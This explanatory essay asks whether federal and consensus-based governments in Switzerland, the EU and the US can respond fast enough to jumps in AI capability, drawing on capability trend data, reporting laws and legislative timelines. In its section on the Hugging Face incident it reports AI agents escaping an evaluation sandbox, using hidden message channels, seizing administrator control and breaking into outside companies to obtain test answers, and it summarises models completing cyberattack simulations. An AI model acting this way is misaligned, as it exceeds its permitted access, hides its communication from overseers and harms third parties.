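# Can federal, bottom-up government respond quickly enough to sudden jumps in AI capability?

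## Federal systems, capability jumps and what "quickly enough" means

In a federal system, a central government and regional governments each hold powers that the other cannot remove on its own. Switzerland, with 26 cantons, and the United States, with 50 states, are standard examples. The European Union belongs in the same comparison because, although it is not a state, its 27 member countries share law-making with common institutions. Dividing power protects regions and minorities from a distant majority and lets rules differ where people want different things. It also means many people have to act, or agree, before one rule covers everyone.

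Switzerland and the EU also practise consensus-based policymaking, in which officials consult widely and seek broad agreement among parties, regions and interest groups before they make a rule. Critics have long complained that this takes too long, and the complaint now extends to artificial intelligence. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) every few months. Some of these models can do dangerous things that earlier ones could not, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. A government that wants to limit who may build or use such a model has to act before the ability spreads or does serious damage.

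### How the three systems divide power

The Swiss constitution leaves the cantons every power it does not expressly give the federal government. The cantons run the police, schools and hospitals, and carry out much of federal law. The federal government has a two-chamber parliament and a seven-member executive, the Federal Council, whose seats the main parties share. Voters can force a national vote on a new law passed by parliament if they collect enough signatures, and any change to the constitution needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Each of these stages is a veto point, where a body or the voters can stop a proposal. "Bottom-up" in Switzerland largely means that the people and the cantons granted the federal government its powers and can refuse it new ones.

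The EU's member states gave the Union its powers by treaty and apply most of its law themselves, but new law starts at the centre. The European Commission, the Union's executive, makes nearly all legislative proposals, and the member states' ministers and the elected European Parliament must then agree on a text. Under the principle of subsidiarity, outside the few fields reserved to the Union, it may act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal fails this test. If about a third of their votes go against it, the Commission must reconsider, though it may keep the proposal unchanged. Objections have rarely reached that threshold.

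Frontier AI passes the test fairly easily, because a model on sale in one member state is in practice on sale in all of them. The EU adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and a model that can break into networks is partly a security matter. The EU therefore shares responsibility for such models with 27 governments, even where it has a law.

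The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. The courts read Congress's power over commerce between the states broadly, so it could regulate frontier models if both chambers and the president agreed. Its law would then override, or preempt, conflicting state law. American federalism is bottom-up in that any state can legislate before Congress does, without asking permission, and its rules apply to companies that do business there.

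A Swiss canton or citizens' committee has the most influence on federal legislation when it blocks or delays it, whereas an American state has the most influence when it passes a law before Congress does. EU member states have some of both kinds of influence, since their ministers vote on the common rules and their own parliaments can legislate where the Union has left room.

### What a capability jump looks like in numbers

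A capability jump is a rise in what frontier models can do that is large compared with the previous trend and happens within months or less. Fast but steady progress does not count, because officials can project the trend and plan for where it leads.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each software task by how long a human expert needs to finish it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length it completes about half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled every 196 days (METR, 2026). Progress then quickened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January she had forecast roughly 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than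 40.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported from the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work-week horizon is close to the top of Cotra's range, with six weeks of the year left. Faisal added that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

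The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, and it is the figure that matters for a comparison with the speed of law-making. Cotra's figure of twelve hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite held few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That check could not test for one possible bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

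The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks a similar measure for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The table shows what such doubling times imply if they hold.

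| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | Software tasks, METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 3.6 months | Software tasks, METR's update of November 2026 | 10 times | 100 times |

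If a law takes two years to pass, the old software trend implies that models will by then be working on tasks about ten times longer than when drafting began. The new trend implies tasks about a hundred times longer.

AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the steeper cyber trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the time, AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. Its tests on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, show what the change meant in practice.

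The first of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second range, built around industrial control systems. AISI also pointed out that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

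AISI then spent five months building a harder test range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose security design had been reviewed and in which nobody had planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

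Conditions favoured the models here too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, in under eight months, results went from three successes in ten on a weak network to success in every completed run on a hardened one.

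Results on such tests can jump suddenly partly because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 32 steps are independent and the model gets one try at each. With 90% reliability per step, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Steady gains in reliability can therefore take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. AISI's results are consistent with this. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, but only Mythos Preview ever reached the end. Partial progress gives officials some warning, but the harm comes from completed attacks, which arrive abruptly.

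### The response-time test

Whether a government is quick enough depends on two durations. Response time is the time from the first appearance of a capability to a rule or order that binds those who develop or use it. It has three parts:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to apply

The noticing stage of a response ends when someone with authority knows what the model can do. Deciding ends when a legislature, minister or agency has adopted a measure, and applying ends when the measure becomes binding. The time available runs from the capability's first appearance until it can do serious harm or is widely available. A response is quick enough if it takes less than the time available.

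Because the parts add up, a parliament that can pass a law in a week gains little if officials learn of the capability a year late. A government can also do some of the work beforehand by writing a prepared power into law, meaning a power or duty that an authority can use when a stated condition is met. Most of the deciding is then over before the capability appears. Speed is necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't cover whether the rule is any good, and a hasty rule aimed at the wrong danger would pass it.

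The capability behind the attack on the small network had appeared by 7 April 2026, and AISI reported it that month, so noticing it took about three weeks at most. In June, eight to twelve weeks after that date, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It is debatable whether the order completed the response, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and binds companies only as far as those agencies can then require something of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the order as an incremental move in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) and asked for mandatory testing, with power to block or reverse a release. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was still offering an early outline of what such legislation might contain. If the response ends only when a federal law of that kind is passed, it had lasted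 237 days by then and was still unfinished.

The time available is harder to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that a second developer matched the capability when GPT-5.5 became the next model to complete the small range. Wider availability can be estimated roughly from Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, some of which anyone can download. Counting from 7 April, this suggests the capability will be widely available between October 2026 and April 2027. By this estimate, the June order came in time, at least for what it required, but a federal testing law would have to pass and take effect by the spring of 2027 at the latest. The estimate assumes that hacking ability spreads at the same pace as general ability, but it could spread faster or slower.

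A stricter aim leaves much less time. AISI's four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, having rated its cyber capability "Critical", and AISI's public report followed on 1 December. The model launched with its safeguards on, so the launch was not the moment of serious harm. But a government that had wanted to use those tests to decide whether the launch should go ahead would have had only days, and no legislature routinely makes laws that fast.

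### Who sets the time available

Governments control how quickly they respond, but the time they have depends partly on how hard each ability is to reach and partly on decisions by AI companies and the governments with authority over them. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Two months later, his company acted on the idea. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model.

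The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and the security around its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

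Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the future course of AI, reached a much smaller number in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thought this slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, whereas Lifland was measuring when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's research continues while the big training run waits. If the model is right, a company has to hold back pretraining for two to three weeks to gain one day. The total gain is shorter than the week's notice that US House committees normally give before a hearing.

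Other choices appear to gain more time. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. The waiting period works better in the model because it interrupts the loop in which each new system speeds up work on its successor. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions, and nobody has yet tried such a rule for long enough to check them.

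None of this gives governments more time to respond to a capability that already exists. That time depends on whether a company sells the model to everyone, how good its safeguards are, and whether an intruder could copy the weights. Anthropic's extra work on weight security is meant to reduce the last of these risks. The time also depends on rivals. If one company holds back a model for three months but another releases an equally capable one after three weeks, governments have three weeks to respond.

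People disagree about how much time to try to gain. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because they think getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Their disagreement depends on how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. A legally required waiting period would give governments more time for every later response, but legislators would first have to pass it at the ordinary speed of law-making.

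### Two intuitions about many governments

People who think about this problem tend to start from one of two ideas, and both are reasonable.

According to the first, a system with many governments will be late. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. He was describing one national legislature, and dividing power further should make things worse, because every veto point is another chance for a proposal to fail. If a proposal has to clear three bodies and has a 70% chance at each, it passes about a third of the time, and even then it has to wait for the slowest body.

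Amodei partly defends slowness in government. Because governments hold grave powers, he thinks it is usually good that they do not use them hastily. He also recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI risks would take, so a detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers.

The second intuition is that a system with many governments is more likely to contain one that acts early. If each of 50 legislatures independently had a one-in-ten chance of passing a useful rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%. The true figure is lower because legislatures hear from the same companies and copy one another's bills. The recent American record still gives the idea some support. Amodei lists laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety procedures in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic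 helped to pass in 2025 and early 2026 while asking for a federal standard. In late November 2026 he was still asking Congress for frontier legislation.

Acting early helps only if the rule applies to the people whose conduct it needs to change. California has an unusual advantage because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A Swiss canton that passed the same law as California on the same day could govern how its own hospitals and police use a frontier model, but it could not regulate the company training the next one. An attacker using that model from abroad could still reach the canton's networks.

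## How governments find out that a capability has jumped

The engineers who train and test a model are usually the first to know that it can do something new. They then have to tell the company's leaders, the company has to tell a public agency, and the agency has to tell whoever can issue an order. The information can get stuck at any of these steps. Governments can speed this up by requiring companies to report or by testing models themselves. Otherwise, they depend on whistleblowers, victims and outside researchers.

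### What developers must tell American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours and must go to whichever authority fits the case, for instance the police. Four kinds of event count:

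- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation set out to provoke does not count.

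Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four require actual harm, by which time the government would probably know anyway. A model that has just become able to break into company networks, but has not yet done so, does not by itself trigger any of them.

Another duty in SB 53 is more likely to reveal a jump. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries should show a jump early, because companies tend to use their newest models internally before selling them. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that rules like this can reward a company for assessing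 less.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send. It may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Both documents are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies' claimed trade secrets may be blacked out even in the incident reports that lawmakers receive. Cal OES will publish nothing systematic until 2027, when the first of its yearly reports to lawmakers is due, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

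Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York gives developers 72 hours to report one, while California gives them 15 days. They also object that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government would often be best placed to act on such information.

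Employees may alert the government to a jump that other channels miss. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical incident risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not extend this protection to outside evaluation firms, which see some of the same evidence.

### Reports and alerts in the EU

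The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises such models. They must do so "without undue delay", and the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed the industry's code of practice in full. The code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

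Under the Act, too, a serious incident is one that has already led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that incidents with "high-risk" applications, such as hiring software, fall under a separate article. Those reports go to national authorities. The duty to report to the AI Office begins only when a company places a model on the market, which leaves a gap for models kept in the laboratory, according to The Next Web.

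The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts warn the AI Office without waiting for an incident or for the company's cooperation. The panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The alert must set out the panel's facts and reasons. After informing the board of member-state representatives, the AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel's limited access to evidence weakens the alert. The experts cannot inspect an unreleased model on their own authority, though they can ask the Commission to request information from its developer. Two other European channels can reveal a capability before it causes harm, but both rely on the company. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks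 once a model's capabilities bring it under the systemic-risk rules, and companies that have signed the code of practice send the AI Office a safety and security report on each such model.

The Next Web reported that the AI Office could first use its powers to demand documents and model access on 2 August 2026, and that the unit using them had 36 people.

### Testing before release

A government that tests models can learn of a jump in capability before it causes an incident. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave the result to British officials, and soon the public, before anyone had used the model to take over a real company's network. AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*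 (2025), which retells OpenAI's own account, describes teams from both bodies probing the company's products, waiting for stronger safeguards and then probing again. Their work led to vulnerability reports and fixes.

These institutes see a model early, though only days early in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra, and other governments see the results later. Neither institute has to share its results with an American state, a canton or an EU member.

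The company also decides who gets access to a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not put it on general sale. All the launch partners it named were based in the United States, and none was a government. AISI had access because Anthropic allowed it. The AI Office could not have demanded access, because its enforcement powers would not begin for another four months. A hospital in Zurich or a ministry in Lisbon had no right to access either, and had to rely on Anthropic's announcement and AISI's report.

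A small jurisdiction could still do some testing itself. At the median cost that AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, the computing for twelve attempts on AISI's hardest range comes to about $2,000. The larger expense is building the range, which took five months of work. A canton with a few good security engineers could run simpler tests on products already on sale to help it decide what its own police and hospitals should use. It could not switch off the safeguards or try an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

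Models that anyone can download are the exception, because a state or a small EU member can test them as thoroughly as it likes. But if the best of them trail the leading American models by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei's remark suggests, the tests will confirm a jump at about the time the new capability becomes widely available.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

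The dates from inside the company come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it on 26 August. METR (2026) published an independent investigation the same day. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Mission Local reported that the three had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. The table's entry for May therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

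According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. That leaves a window of about a day in which OpenAI could have done so.

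| Date (2026) | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Sees an agent using an unapproved message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Trace a security alert to the hacking evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system. Leaders do not grasp that the agents are communicating |
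| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumes hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security team | Investigates a new alert about its internal systems |
| By 20 July | FBI | Has heard from Hugging Face |
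| 20 July | OpenAI | Connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 20–21 July | European Commission | Hears from OpenAI, if the official's account is right |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Tells the public |

The news was first delayed inside OpenAI. Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public statement, and for most of that time the people who had seen the warning signs were not the ones who could have stopped the evaluations. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reporting duty can do little about this kind of delay, because a company's leaders can't report warning signs they haven't been told about.

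California law probably would not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena found each part of the law's fourth category, the deception clause, uncertain. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the evaluation was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But the incident caused little financial damage and no injury, so it was hard to argue that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On 10 August a deputy director of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

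If the definition had covered each of the early signs, and the deadline had run from the day somebody at OpenAI saw them, a 15-day deadline would have required a report of the 26 May sign by 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June. A wider definition would have made more difference than a shorter deadline, but a report of the June alert would have been due before the break-in only under the shorter deadline.

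Pre-release testing had a gap here too. AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's first statement (2026) cited that work as evidence that such models could sustain long, complex cyber operations, so British officials knew about the general capability. But the research prototype did most of the damage, and pre-release tests do not cover models with no release date.

Authorities learned more only slowly after 21 July. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI a letter of questions on 31 July. In August, 15 states jointly demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which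 the Commission made public in October. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's public statement, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Scattered reports and silenced ones

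By the autumn, the FBI, the Commission, Cal OES, members of Congress and the attorneys general of many states each had some of the information. One objection to federal systems is that dividing information this way wastes it, because an official who sees one odd incident may take it for a fluke when seeing ten would let them recognise a trend. In this case there was a trend, as OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, and a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

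The counterargument is that a single channel is easier to silence and can fail. If Cal OES had been the only place to report, the official record of the Hugging Face break-in would be a finding that it fell below the threshold. Instead, the victim went to the FBI and then made the break-in public. Outside researchers found the wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission. The California attorney general's investigation produced the figure of 80, although the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI denies being secretive and points to its technical report and the independent investigation it commissioned.

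For incidents, the reply is the stronger argument, but extra channels help only if they fail for different reasons. If three channels each miss an event 30% of the time, independently, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, so an event that falls outside it is missed in all three states, and the chance of a miss stays at 30%. The channels that worked in July were of different kinds: a victim, a police agency, a foreign regulator and a prosecutor with subpoenas.

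The objection is stronger for capabilities that have not yet caused harm. There is no victim to publish an account, and the evidence is in internal-use summaries, test results and the company's own files. Because these are confidential, outsiders cannot piece them together as they did with the break-in, and officials in Sacramento and Brussels may each hold only half of the evidence needed to see a pattern. The AI Act does let the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. Switzerland would have more to gain from it, because it is outside the EU and has no frontier developer of its own to question.

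## Law by consensus: Switzerland and the European Union

Once officials know what a new model can do, lawmakers still have to turn that knowledge into a binding rule. In Switzerland and the EU, many separate bodies have to agree first, and both have been working on AI rules for years. The Swiss government ordered its first study of possible AI rules in November 2023 and plans to send a draft law out for consultation in spring 2027. The EU took just over three years to pass the AI Act and then amended it in about eight months. The same institutions were involved both times, so the number of bodies that have to agree can't fully explain why the original act took so long.

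### Why agreement among many takes time

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of the problem in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group, such as a coalition party or a second chamber, that must agree before policy can change. Tsebelis assumes that each veto player has a favourite policy and accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that favourite than the existing law is, so a new law can pass only if all of them prefer it to the old one.

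Suppose three parties must agree on how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current law is at 4.

| Party | Favourite | Would accept, with the law at 4 | Would accept, with the law at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| C | 8 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| All three | | No change | 0 to 6 |

With the law at 4, B and C could agree on anything up to 6, but A wants looser rules, so nothing changes. Adding a fourth party that prefers 6 would make no difference, because it would accept everything B and C both accept. In the theory, having many veto players blocks change mainly when some of them want very different things.

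The last column shows a possible effect of a capability jump. A law written for weaker models may restrain stronger ones so little that it is effectively a 0, even though its text is unchanged. Even A then wants stricter rules, and all three parties would accept anything up to 6. A large enough jump can therefore make agreement easier, provided that the parties notice it and interpret it the same way.

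Tsebelis tested the theory on labour law in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose coalition parties stood further apart passed fewer significant laws on working time and working conditions. The main objection, which Steffen Ganghof pressed in a 2003 article, is that the researcher has to decide who counts as a veto player and what each one wants. Researchers can easily infer both from the outcome, since after any failed bill they can find somebody who must have opposed it. The theory also treats preferences as fixed, although consultations are meant to give people a chance to change their minds. And it predicts whether a law can pass, but only indirectly how long that will take.

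Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, described a narrower problem in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). His examples were German federalism and the European Community's farm policy. Scharpf's argument has three premises:

- The central level can decide only with the direct consent of the member governments.
- That consent has to be unanimous, or nearly so.
- If the governments fail to agree, the old policy continues.

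Any government that benefits from the old policy can then keep it in place, however badly it fits new circumstances. The others cannot act alone, because the matter is now decided jointly. They also cannot easily change the voting rule, because that requires the consent of the governments that benefit from it, which is why Scharpf called the arrangement a trap.

Critics replied that the EU has found ways out, and Scharpf accepted much of this in 2006. The Commission can shape the agenda because it proposes the laws, the EU's Court of Justice can change what an existing law means in practice, and ministers now pass most laws by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population.

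The AI Act shows how a voting rule can limit the power of a few states to block a law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the large models behind chatbots. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three have about 47% of the population, but they were one state short. Within weeks, negotiators agreed on binding duties. Under a unanimity rule, any one of the three could have blocked those duties.

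### How Switzerland makes a federal law

A Swiss bill goes through many stages, although no body needs unanimity to pass it. It usually starts with an order from the Federal Council or a motion from parliament, and a ministry then writes a preliminary draft. The government next holds a consultation, or *Vernehmlassung*, inviting comments from all 26 cantons, the parties in parliament and the national associations of towns, employers and unions. Anyone else may reply too. By law, the consultation must last at least three months.

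Officials then summarise the replies, revise the draft and send it to parliament with an explanatory report. The two chambers debate it one after the other. They normally meet in four sessions a year of about three weeks each. If they disagree, the bill goes back and forth until they agree or a joint committee finds a compromise. After the final vote, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a national vote. Eight cantons together can also force one. Only then can the Federal Council set the date the law takes effect, often after writing detailed ordinances.

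The whole process takes about five years by textbook estimates, with wide variation. Two recent digital laws illustrate the stages.

| Stage | Data Protection Act (revised) | Electronic identity law (second attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 3.5 months, from December 2016 | 4 months, from June 2022 |
| Evaluating replies and preparing the bill | 5 months | 13 months |
| Both chambers | 36 months | 13 months |
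| Referendum | Nobody forced a vote | Vote 9 months after adoption |
| From opening of consultation | 80 months to taking effect | 39 months to the popular vote |

Voters rejected the first electronic identity law in March 2021, with 64% against, and approved a second version in September 2025 with 50.4% in favour. Opponents force a referendum on only about one in fifteen of the laws they could challenge, but a defeat delays a law by so many years that ministries negotiate with likely opponents beforehand to avoid a vote. These efforts take up much of the time Swiss law-making requires.

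Consultations can also lead to more consultations. Swico, the trade association of the Swiss digital industry, reports that two ordinances on surveillance of post and telecommunications were out for comment from 29 January to 6 May 2025. Identical motions in both chambers then called on the Federal Council to rework the drafts fundamentally and consult again. For large proposals, evaluating the replies alone takes months. The consultation on the new package of treaties with the EU closed at the end of October 2025, and the foreign ministry's 129-page account of the replies, EDA's *Paket «Stabilisierung und Weiterentwicklung der Beziehungen Schweiz–EU (Bilaterale III)»* (2026), is dated 13 March 2026.

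### The Swiss timetable for AI

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked two ministries for an overview of possible approaches to AI regulation. The result, the *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), appeared almost fifteen months later, on 12 February 2025. A coordination group of around 25 federal offices oversaw the work. Officials met the conference of cantonal governments in September 2024, and about ten cantons took part in an open forum where companies and campaigners could present their views. All this came before the formal consultation, in which the cantons respond officially.

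The overview set out three approaches, each going further than the one before:

1. Carry on with rules for particular sectors and topics.
2. Ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with either minimal or broader changes to Swiss law.
3. Ratify the convention and also adopt rules modelled on the EU's AI Act.

The Federal Council chose to adopt the Council of Europe's AI convention without copying the EU's AI Act. It signed the convention on 27 March 2025, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a briefing by the law firm Kellerhals Carrard. Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* reports that the justice ministry was originally due to have a draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 the government published an interim report instead. The consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund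 zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

That delay of a few months is small by Swiss standards. But at METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, AI models' time horizons would double between December and April.

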